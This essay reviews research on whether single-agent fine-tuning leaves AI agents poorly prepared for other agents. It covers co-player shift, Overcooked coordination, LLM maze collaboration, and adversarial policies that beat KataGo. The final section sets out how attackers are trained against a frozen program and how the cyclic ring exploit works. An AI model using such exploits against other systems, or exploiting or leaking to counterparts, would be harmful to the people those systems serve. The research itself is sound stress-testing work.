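# Does single-agent fine-tuning leave AI systems miscalibrated for deployment among other agents?

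## What the distribution-shift account claims

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text. Companies increasingly use these models as agents, which pursue a task over many steps and deal with other parties. They buy from sellers, haggle for clients, act on reports from other agents and share code with them. In most of the training that turned these models from text predictors into assistants, the model either answered one user who wanted its help or worked alone on a problem with a checkable answer. *Single-agent fine-tuning* is training of this kind, done after the model has learned to predict text, in which no other party both has its own goals and adapts to the model.

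Learning systems often do badly on data unlike the data they learned from, a problem called distribution shift. The distribution-shift account holds that models fail among other agents because fine-tuning showed them too few such agents, or only cooperative ones, so they have the wrong expectations and habits for dealing with agents that compete with them or lie to them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a taxonomy of risks published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the broadest statement of the account. It describes the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of distribution shift, one that single-agent methods ignore or treat as a given. Its example is a negotiating agent that trained against counterparts with too few tactics and becomes catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high. The paper's main concern is mixed-motive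 games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A bargain depends on what each side believes the other will accept, whereas two drivers deciding which side of the road to use can settle it by talking.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that developers train today's agents as if every other agent were part of a fixed environment, which can fail once the others react. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report on experiments with the company's Claude models, makes the narrower claim that agents have had "limited exposure" to senders who want to exploit them, because in most applications they only have to carry out a user's instructions.

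The distribution-shift account includes three separate criticisms of single-agent fine-tuning: it has too little variety, doesn't allow for other agents' reactions, and includes too few bad actors. Evidence for one criticism may not support the others.

### Who else is present during training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, which produces a *base model*. The collection includes many accounts of deception and competition, such as fraud trials, spy novels, poker manuals and price wars. But nothing the model outputs during pretraining changes what anyone in the text does next.

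Developers then fine-tune it, usually first on demonstrations of good answers and then on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores become the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. At this stage the model interacts with users, who are mostly sincere and benefit when it helps them. Developers also include users who ask for forbidden things, to teach refusal, but refusing to give someone bomb-making instructions is a different problem from dealing with a seller who wants to know your budget.

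Reinforcement learning on solo tasks often involves no other participant, not even a user. The model makes several attempts at a mathematics problem or a program, an automatic check assigns each a reward, and an algorithm such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loyal Agents* that RLHF, DPO and GRPO are mostly used to make models helpful, harmless and honest. Those aims do not settle what a buyer's agent should answer when the seller asks how flexible the buyer is on price. A candid reply is honest and helps the seller, but it costs the buyer money.

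However, some fine-tuning now involves other agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson reports that leading laboratories now train some agents to work under an orchestrating agent, and that Anthropic has trained Claude to resist adversarial agents. How far the account applies to a given model therefore depends on which other agents its training included.

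### Co-players as part of the environment

The standard model for several agents acting in one changing situation is the *Markov game*. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each player, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a, b). This rule gives the probability that state s′ follows state s when the agent takes action a and its *co-players*, all the other agents whose actions affect the outcome, take actions b. The co-players choose according to a policy π(b | s), which gives a probability for each action in each state.

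Our agent controls only a. To predict what its own action will lead to, it has to average over what the others might do:

$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives this formula for the environment as one player experiences it. Even if P is fixed, like the rules of chess, P′ changes whenever π changes, and so do the agent's expected rewards.

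Treating other agents as part of the environment is harmless in itself. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem when the others do not learn, even if they choose at random, so single-agent methods suffice. Those methods lose their guarantees when the other agents adapt to the history of play.

*Co-player shift* is a change in π between training and deployment. In the ordinary kind, the model's behaviour doesn't affect the new π, as when a firm moves its purchasing agent to a country with weaker consumer law, where more of the suppliers cheat everybody. In *adversarial selection*, opponents choose their behaviour to exploit this particular model, so the new π depends on the model's own policy.

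*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of how a deployed model changes the data it later receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the work that followed, writes the resulting data distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the deployed model's parameters. Retraining on the new data changes θ, which changes the data again.

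A simple online shopping set-up can produce such a loop. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) had an AI buyer choose among eight products over 200 trials, with the positions shuffled. The experimenters then gave a second model each product's share of the purchases and asked it to rewrite one product's description to appeal more to that buyer, without inventing features. The new description therefore depended on the buyer's habits. *Toolflation* (2026) repeats the process in rounds. Each seller agent sees every current description and how often buyers selected each tool in the last round, but not what the buyers asked for. Its only instruction is to get selected more often.

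### A supplier who may lie

A purchasing agent can trust a supplier's description or pay to check it. Trusting earns 10 if the supplier is honest and loses 40 if it lies. Checking earns 7 if the supplier is honest and loses 3 if it lies. In the notation above, a is trust or check, b is honesty or a lie, and π is the share p of suppliers that lie. The expected payoffs are 10 − 50p for trusting and 7 − 10p for checking.

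Trusting is better on average with 2% liars (9.0 against 6.8) but much worse with 30% (−5 against 4.0), and the two policies do equally well at 7.5%. An agent that learned to trust in the 2% market learned the right policy for that market, but the same policy is wrong in the 30% market, even though the payoffs for each outcome have not changed.

The agent's forecasts suffer too. *Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a system assigns and the frequencies with which things happen. The *Brier score* is a common measure of forecasting error that penalises bad calibration: the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so that lower is better. Suppose the agent remains 98% sure of honesty when only 70% of suppliers are honest. Its expected score is

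$$0.70 \times (1-0.98)^2 + 0.30 \times (0-0.98)^2 \approx 0.288$$

An agent that said 70% would score 0.21, the part of the error due to the suppliers' unpredictability. The remaining 0.078 is the square of the gap between 98% and 70%. In the old market, the 98% forecast scored about 0.02. Nothing in the agent has changed, so calling a model well calibrated makes little sense without saying which other agents it is working among. *MARGIN* (2026), which presents a method for correcting the confidence that models state when they work in a team, makes a similar point about tasks: a record of past calibration helps only as far as it stays relevant to the new work.

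Bad forecasts do not always cost money. An agent that is 90% sure of honesty in the 70% market is miscalibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. But it still expects 10% liars, which is above the 7.5% threshold for checking, so it checks and loses nothing.

Trusting earns less when liars target agents that do not check, even if the market-wide share of lies stays at 2%. Suppose 100 buyers each receive 98 honest offers, and the market also contains 200 lying offers. If the lies are spread evenly, trusting earns an average of 9.0 per offer, as before. Now suppose 90 buyers check, ten trust, and the liars can tell which is which. Each trusting buyer receives 20 lies alongside its 98 honest offers, so 17% of its offers are lies and its average payoff falls to about 1.5. The checkers receive no lies and earn 7 per offer. If only one buyer trusts, it receives all 200 lies and loses an average of nearly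 24 per offer.

A buyer that checks meets no liars, so its record supports a forecast that it will meet none, but that forecast fails once the buyer acts on it and stops checking. Perdomo and colleagues define an equilibrium for such cases, called performative stability, in which predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them, not against past outcomes. Game theory offers a cruder protection, the *security level*, which is the payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Here it is −3 if the buyer checks and −40 if it trusts.

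### Three faults that "miscalibrated" covers

An agent may trust suppliers in the market where 30% of them lie because it has *wrong probabilities* and thinks only 2% lie. This is miscalibration in the strict sense, and a Brier score can detect it.

It may instead have the *right probabilities and not act on them*. When asked how many suppliers lie, it answers 30%, but it still trusts the next one, giving up 9 per deal. Anthropic's diagnosis is of this type. It found that every Claude model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but wasn't disposed to use that knowledge unprompted.

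A system may instead have an *excess of cooperation or aggression*. A buyer that correctly forecasts that 30% of suppliers lie, but values a supplier's goodwill at 10 per deal, acts consistently with its forecast and values when it declines to check, but its owner gets the −5. An overly aggressive buyer cheats an honest supplier when a fair deal would have served its owner better. More accurate forecasts would not correct either buyer's behavior.

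Forecasts and choices do come apart in experiments. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents built from the same 1,625 scenarios of AI use. One set described users as mostly helping others, another as mostly exploiting them. The copies then played a trust game: the model holds 10 dollars and sends some of it to a partner, the sum triples, and the partner may return a part. When the partner was an AI-assistant user with ten generous exchanges on record, both copies expected about 15 dollars back from sending all 10. The "prosocial" copy sent 8.6 and the "antisocial" copy 3.7. A test of forecasts alone would have found almost no difference between them. (Whether the antisocial copy failed to use its forecast or simply disliked the partner, these numbers cannot settle.)

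*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that training models to be helpful assistants made them less cooperative in repeated games. It tested seven open model families in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do. For each family, it compared base models, models trained on demonstrations, and models further trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. When the visible history grew from two rounds to forty, cooperation in the six games with two possible actions fell by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 for demonstration-trained models and 11 for those with the further training. With the longer history, both kinds of fine-tuned model cooperated less on average than the base models in each of the six games.

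That result counts against the simple claim that fine-tuning makes assistants too friendly, though the base models are a questionable baseline for cooperation. In the study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated between 53% and 54% of the time whether cooperation was well rewarded or barely worthwhile, which is close to choosing at random between the two available actions. Fine-tuning may have replaced this near-random behaviour with a response to incentives, which favoured defection in each round. The models were also small, with at most about eight billion parameters.

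### The objection from pretraining and context

The main objection is that pretraining text already contains many examples of deceit and competition, and a capable model can infer from context that it is negotiating rather than assisting a user. If so, fine-tuning with cooperative users does little harm, because the model retains what it learned about deception and applies it when it encounters deceptive agents.

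How well this works depends on how strongly fine-tuning has biased the agent's starting assumptions. Suppose the purchasing agent considers two possibilities, a clean market with 2% liars and a dirty one with 30%, and begins 99% sure that the market is clean. By Bayes' rule, each lie it discovers multiplies the odds of a dirty market by 15, and each honest deal multiplies them by about 0.71. If the market is in fact dirty and evidence arrives at the average rate, the agent's estimate of the share of liars passes 7.5% after about six deals. If fine-tuning has instead left the agent giving a dirty market a one-in-a-million chance, this takes about 22 deals. Learning at either speed doesn't help with a single large deal, or against a liar who behaves well until the stakes rise.

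In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, the broad class that includes language models, against diverse co-players. The models learned to adapt to each co-player within a single episode, with no change to their parameters. This left them open to extortion, and the resulting mutual pressure led them to cooperate. The study is a good argument that context can be enough for a model to adapt to its co-players. But these models learned to do so by training with varied co-players, which single-agent fine-tuning lacks.

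The evidence from the trust games is also mixed. After a partner's record of three exploitative exchanges, both of Kumar and colleagues' copies sent nothing, as the objection would predict. After ten such exchanges, the antisocial copy sent almost nothing, while the prosocial copy sent 4.3 dollars. The prosocial copy became more trusting with more evidence of exploitation, which sensible updating would not produce. In the same study, antisocial documents shifted the models' stated beliefs even when they made up only 1% of the training tokens, so a small share of later training text could change what the models had learned about people in pretraining.

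Pretraining may also cause problems on its own. Hammond and colleagues list human tendencies that models could absorb from human text, including vengefulness and the mistaken belief that one side's gain is always the other's loss. A model that fails for this reason was trained on too much conflict, or on the wrong kind.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

Three other explanations could account for much of the same behaviour. The model may lack *general capability*, so that it loses track of who said what or cannot reason two steps ahead. It may be ruthless out of *obedience to the stated objective*, because someone told it to maximise profit. Or the agents may be in a *bad equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, and some equilibria are bad for everyone. For example, in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players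 who predict each other perfectly both defect.

| Explanation | If the model is stronger | If the instruction changes | If training includes more varied co-players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Little improvement while the company in training stays the same | Some improvement, if the instruction describes the new company | Clear improvement, largest for the kinds of co-player added |
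| Lack of capability | Improvement everywhere, solo tasks included | Little change | No more improvement than from other practice of equal difficulty |
| Obedience to the objective | The same conduct, more effective | Conduct changes at once | Little change while the objective stays |
| Bad equilibrium | Little improvement, perhaps a quicker collapse | Improvement only if enough players receive it | Possibly worse, if each learns to exploit the rest |

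More than one explanation can be true, and different failures may have different causes. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination, where agents share a goal but still get in each other's way, to fade as models improve. Conflict between agents with different goals could get worse as they do, because the difficulty lies in the goals. They also cite an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which successive generations of agents inherited successful strategies in a social dilemma. Populations of Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and populations of Gemini agents often less than 60%, although the models started with similar capabilities, so capability cannot fully explain the difference.

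Hammond and colleagues' own demonstration comes closer to isolating the effect of fine-tuning. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each copy had learned a rule that works among drivers who share it, but was then paired with one that had learned the opposite. The experimenters chose conflicting rules on purpose, so the result shows that the mechanism is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

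Obedience does not easily explain a result from *You Only Align Once* (2026). Two populations of 100 language-model agents received identical prompts telling them to exploit others in Sugarscape, a simulated world of scarce resources and trade. Agents that had earlier learned to cooperate completed 91.5% of their trades, while unmodified agents completed 21.6%. Because the prompts were identical, the difference came from training. The same paper also provides some support for the equilibrium explanation. Placing one cooperative agent among unmodified agents built on the model LLaMA raised cooperation from 65% to 92%, with no retraining of the others. Kumar and colleagues saw the reverse in a simulation of a shared resource. When one antisocial agent joined four ordinary ones, all 15 groups collapsed before the twelve-month mark, whereas 14 of 15 groups survived when the fifth agent was prosocial.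 That one agent can so easily change the outcome suggests that these groups have more than one equilibrium. But the groups would also collapse in this way if the four ordinary agents had never met an exploiter in training and did not know how to contain one.

The most direct test of the distribution-shift account is to add opponents to training and change nothing else, which is hard to do. Huang and colleagues trained models of eight billion parameters against another language model that tried to reconstruct the client's private facts from each reply. In single exchanges, leakage fell by 31 to 44 percentage points. A smaller model given the same training did no worse afterwards on four benchmarks of mathematics and narrative reasoning, though the researchers checked this with only one random seed. These results fit the account well, but the reward was task success minus half the leakage,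 so the models received a new objective as well as an opponent, and either could have produced the improvement. The opponent also never learned, so in terms of the formula above, the models trained in a single-agent environment with a different, fixed π. This prepares them for ordinary co-player shift but leaves adversarial selection untested.

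## Cooperating with an unfamiliar partner: Overcooked agents and maze-solving language models

Co-player shift can cause failures even when everyone wants the same outcome. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why with two small games in which an agent assumes that a human will play perfectly. In the competitive game, overestimating the human does no harm, because the agent takes the branch that guarantees it 3 points and gets 7 if the human blunders. In the cooperative game, the same assumption leads the agent to try for a shared prize of 8, and if the human blunders, they both get 1, the worst result available.

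### Self-play in a shared kitchen

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. A round lasts 400 steps.

The researchers trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent learns alongside copies of itself, and others in small populations that learned by playing one another. They also recorded people cooking together, about 16 games per kitchen, and fitted a model that predicts a person's next move. They trained another agent to cook with this human model. They then tested the agents with a second human model, fitted to different recordings.

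Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the test partner, with whom they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. The partner's clumsiness explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained with that partner scored much better. The agent trained with the other human model came closer to that score than the self-play agents did.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two.

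| Kitchen | What the cooks have to coordinate | How the agent trained with a human model did with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Keeping out of each other's way | Better than self-play agents and than two people together |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who does which job, given who stands closer to what | The same from one starting position; it learned poorly from the other |
| Coordination Ring | Which way round to walk | Better than self-play agents and than two people together |
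| Forced Coordination | Passing ingredients between separate rooms | Less well; the human model was a bad likeness |
| Counter Circuit | Handing onions over a counter instead of carrying them round | Less well, for the same reason |

The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, probably because people worked out the agents' habits and adjusted to them. The researchers left out 41 games, including many in which participants mostly got in the agent's way to see what would happen. With those included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

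People had to work out private conventions that the agents had developed by training with copies of themselves. In Coordination Ring, the cooks can walk clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as both go the same way. Once an agent happens to favour one direction, its copy does too, and the reward for delivering soups strengthens the habit. The agent gets no practice at giving way, and when paired with people, it kept colliding with them until they moved. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for a soup there while their human partner filled the bottom one.

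A self-play agent trains with itself as its partner, so its policy is in effect a forecast of what its partner will do. Carroll and colleagues scored these implied forecasts against what people did and found them poor and often confidently wrong. This is close to miscalibration in the strict sense, although the agents never stated a probability.

The human model never changed, so the agent that learned with it was training in a single-agent environment, whereas the self-play agents had a partner that adapted throughout. This complicates the distribution-shift account, because training with an adaptive partner gave no protection, and training with a fixed partner that behaved more like a person worked better. The result supports the criticism that training has too little variety, but not the criticism that it ignores other agents' reactions.

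### Measuring dependence on a familiar partner

Cross-play means pairing agents from separate training runs. If they do much worse together than with their usual partners, they have learned those partners' habits along with the game. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on this, which they call joint policy correlation. They repeat the same training several times, changing only the random seed, and then pair every first player with every second player. If D is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and O that of pairs that did not, the proportional loss is

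$$R_- = \frac{D - O}{D}$$

They tried it on laser tag, in which players with a limited view score by hitting each other with a beam of light. On the smallest map, familiar pairs earned 30.44 points and unfamiliar pairs 20.03, a loss of 34%. On two larger maps the losses were 63% and 72%. The unfamiliar players had trained on the same game with the same algorithm for just as long. Laser tag isn't cooperative, so these figures measure how closely two players had adapted to each other in general, rather than teamwork specifically. When the players only had to gather apples or walk to a destination, the losses were 0.3% and 2.2%, presumably because neither player needed to take much account of the other.

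Lanctot and colleagues then trained each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones, which cut the laser-tag losses to between 5.5% and 15%. On the hardest map, this lowered the score with familiar partners slightly, from 20.2 to 18.7, but nearly tripled the score with unfamiliar ones, from 5.7 to 15.9.

### Practising with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, applied the idea to Overcooked. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random seeds and saved each at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. Agents from different seeds learned different conventions, and those saved earlier were less skilled. The researchers then trained a new agent to cook with all 96 frozen partners.

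When paired with a model of human play, the new agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per round, compared with 4.7 when the training pool left out untrained and half-trained partners. The gap was wider with a partner that moved at random, 8.6 deliveries compared with 1.0. Training with incompetent partners therefore mattered a great deal, and more than the number of partners did. A pool built from four self-play agents gave 8.4 deliveries, and going from 32 to 128 added almost nothing.

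In a study with 114 people, the agent delivered more soups than agents trained through self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a human model. That population also had 32 members, but agents that share a reward and learn together tend to end up playing alike, so a large group of partners is not necessarily varied.

Carroll and colleagues had considered the possibility that their human model helped only because its erratic play put the agent in more situations, and thought it unlikely. Strouse and colleagues' result makes it more plausible, because their partners had learned nothing from people. (Their human model was based on only five recorded games per kitchen, however, so a better one might have closed the gap.)

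Work from the past two years has extended this approach but hasn't solved the problem. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners, and its agents outscored earlier methods in the five original kitchens, both in cross-play and with models of human players. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that practice with varied, suboptimal partners also helped agents cooperate with real people. Its human–AI teams still generally scored below its AI–AI teams, which the paper attributes to differences in how well participants knew the game. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness of self-play in kitchens with up to five cooks, where a team has to work with another team it has never met.

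Other researchers have the agent work out its partner's strategy during play. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports success with new agents and new people, but describes the new partners as coming from "a similar strategy space" to the training partners. Working out the partner's strategy also doesn't always help. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a simpler agent that had only practised with a population of partners did better in the Forced Coordination layout.

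### Two language models and half a maze each

Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, language models can talk to each other, so in principle they could agree on a convention in their first two messages. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 32 models from about ten developers.

The task is a maze on a six-by-six grid, with a route of seven to nine steps on average. Two agents each receive a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents have to agree on each move before it counts, and they may talk however they like for up to 50 turns. Another model then reads the conversation and extracts the route. Each model also solves mazes alone under two control conditions, one with the full map and one with both half-maps. The second control separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the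 difficulty of dealing with another agent.

Half the models were nearly perfect alone with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. When the researchers paired each model with a copy of itself, almost all did reliably worse than they had alone. GPT-5 pairs solved 97% of the mazes and o3 pairs 66%, but GPT-4.1 pairs solved 23% and GPT-4.1-mini pairs 1%, although GPT-4.1-mini could solve such mazes alone. Small models distilled from larger ones (trained to reproduce their outputs) declined most. Pairs rarely failed because they ran out of turns.

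In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first gave positions as row then column without saying so, and the second read them as column then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same either way, so the mistake went unnoticed. When one agent had a path at (1,2) and the other had a wall, they settled the conflict by agreeing that the path was a wall. The failure is much like two cooks walking round the ring in opposite directions, but the agents could have prevented it with one sentence stating the coordinate order.

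The agent that spoke first had a large influence. Together, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini solved 52% of the mazes when o3 opened the conversation and 31% when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 spoke first, it set out its whole map, named its coordinate system and asked about the cells it was missing, but when it spoke second, it partly copied the weaker model's style and planned one step at a time.

This suggested a remedy that Davidson and colleagues call relay inference, in which a strong model writes the opening message and a weak model takes over. That one message substantially improved the results of two weak models, even though o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote the message and so could not have revealed the solution. When the strong model joined later, it helped less the longer the weak models had been talking.

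### A training mismatch or a missing skill

Davidson and colleagues conclude that collaboration is a distinct capability that current training does not sufficiently capture. This could mean that the models learned the wrong habits from single-agent training or that they never learned to collaborate. The study does not distinguish between these explanations because it did not train any models or compare any with their base models.

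The maze results count against one version of the mismatch, in which models overfit to a familiar partner. Overcooked agents failed with new partners because they had adapted too closely to their own copies, but the language models failed even with their own copies. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.48 with itself and 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini opened, where 1 means reaching the goal. Overfitting would predict the opposite. (These scores exaggerate the difference, because Claude pairs sometimes split up to explore separately, which the automatic scoring couldn't handle.) The results are still consistent with the broader account, that the models had too little practice with any partner of this kind.

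The success of relay inference fits that broader account. An assistant mostly works with a user who sets the terms, so it gets much more practice at following than at establishing a shared frame of reference. The experiment may have encouraged this habit, since each model received the other agent's messages in the slot normally reserved for the user, labelled by sender. But a good opening message would also help a small model that simply cannot work out what its partner doesn't know.

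GPT-5's near-perfect score favours the missing-skill explanation, and so does the fact that larger models and models that reason at length before answering generally did better. If lack of training with other agents were the only problem, greater capability should have helped less. This is weak evidence because nobody outside the companies that built the models knows which ones were trained with other agents.

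Part of the gap may also come from the set-up. Only models working alone got a chance to review their answer. Every prompt also told the models to hurry because the game was timed. A model working alone loses little by hurrying, but a hurried pair may skip sharing maps. In a sample of conversations, pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, while those that went step by step averaged 0.47. Pairs that shared maps also tended to plan ahead. These are correlations, and stronger models did more of both.

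Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show that the gap persists in newer models and that changing the messages can narrow it without retraining. GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85% of their mazes alone with the full map, but almost none when two copies exchanged full written responses. The researchers had the agents send each other probabilities for the next move instead. Raw probabilities helped little, because models misstate them. For a choice between two actions, Shi and colleagues describe the distortion as

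$$\hat p = \tfrac12 + c\,(p - \tfrac12) + \lambda\,(q - \tfrac12)$$

where p is the probability that the agent's information supports, q is the previous speaker's report, c above 1 means overconfidence, and λ above 0 means deference to the previous speaker. Suppose the evidence supports 40%, the partner has just said 70%, c is 1 and λ is 0.5. The agent then reports 50%, and its partner never learns that it had evidence pointing the other way.

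A small network trained on 100 mazes learned to correct such reports. After four rounds of messages, all four models tested succeeded at least twice as often with its corrections as with their uncorrected probabilities. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule did about as well as the network. Whenever the model favoured up or left, the rule replaced its report with even odds on down and right, one of which is correct 97% of the time in these mazes. Most of GPT-5.4-nano's improvement therefore came from correcting a mistake about mazes rather than from better conveying what the model already knew. With GPT-5, the network did slightly better than the rule, so some of the benefit there may have come from better communication.

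To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on solo mazes and another for just as long with varied partners, then pair each copy with agents it had not encountered in training.

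## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

The cooks in Overcooked and the maze-solving models shared a goal with their partners. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A program that learns Go by playing itself always trains against an opponent that plays to win and improves as fast as it does. If failures against hostile opponents came from single-agent training, such a program should be hard to fool.

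### Strength in self-play and exploitability

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns only from games against itself, as its developer Wu (2019) describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. For any position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses both to explore possible continuations. The number of positions it examines, called visits, measures how much computation goes into choosing a move. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the results of the search and its estimates of the winner match the results of the games.

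This makes KataGo extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, South Korea's top player, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

Exploitability is a different measure. It is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a fixed policy π, compared with perfect play on both sides:

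$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

Here u(σ, π) is the average payoff of an opponent with policy σ, and v is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. A player that always chooses rock draws every game against a copy of itself but loses every game to an opponent that always chooses paper, so its exploitability is 1. If the player keeps learning to beat its latest version, it moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but they all have an exploitability of 1.

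Self-play does not cycle like this in every game. *GARIP* (2026) tested self-play agents by freezing them and training a new opponent against each. Its remedy, which pulls the learner towards a running average of its past policies, helped only in games where self-play cycled. In a small piece-dropping game where self-play did not cycle, *GARIP* found that ordinary self-play produced the agent hardest to exploit.

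Self-play can also leave a blind spot without cycling. If the network misjudges a rare kind of position, its copy misjudges it too, so neither player steers towards such positions or can exploit them. The mistake therefore doesn't lose games in training, and training does little to correct it.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for such blind spots in simulated robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. They froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker only to beat it, using less than 3% as many training steps as the runner had needed. The new blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, but it won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When they hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games,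 so seeing the blocker was making it fall.

Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did almost no harm in this game. The harm came from adversarial selection, in which training picked out behaviour that this particular runner could not handle. In a penalty shoot-out, however, random and limp opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so ordinary co-player shift was enough to cause some failures there.

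Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) applied the method to KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their attacker started with a random network and played against frozen versions of KataGo, beginning with older, weaker ones and moving on to stronger ones that searched more. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which let its search predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights.

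The first attacker needed only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule, and the attacker then lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. They ran the method again on the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and got a second attacker with a completely different strategy. It also beat the unpatched KataGo:

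| KataGo's search per move | Second attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Extra search reduces the weakness but is not a practical fix, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

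### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network treats the ring as safe, so the program plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring. KataGo's developer reports, in a comment on the online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, that in many such positions the misjudgement disappears when someone edits the board to break the ring, even if the inner group remains surrounded.

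Against the attacker, KataGo is miscalibrated in the strict sense. For most of a typical game, it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A constant 99% forecast in games that KataGo loses 97% of the time would have a Brier score of about 0.95 (lower is better), while a constant 50% forecast would score 0.25. KataGo's forecasts are far more accurate in games against itself.

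The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. *Human games*, a collection of records from the project, includes a convincing win against it by a novice on the team. So the novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats top professionals. Ranking players by strength, as Go ratings do, cannot represent these results.

Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine stones at the start, whereas Shin needed to receive two.

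### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo playing with 4,096 visits.

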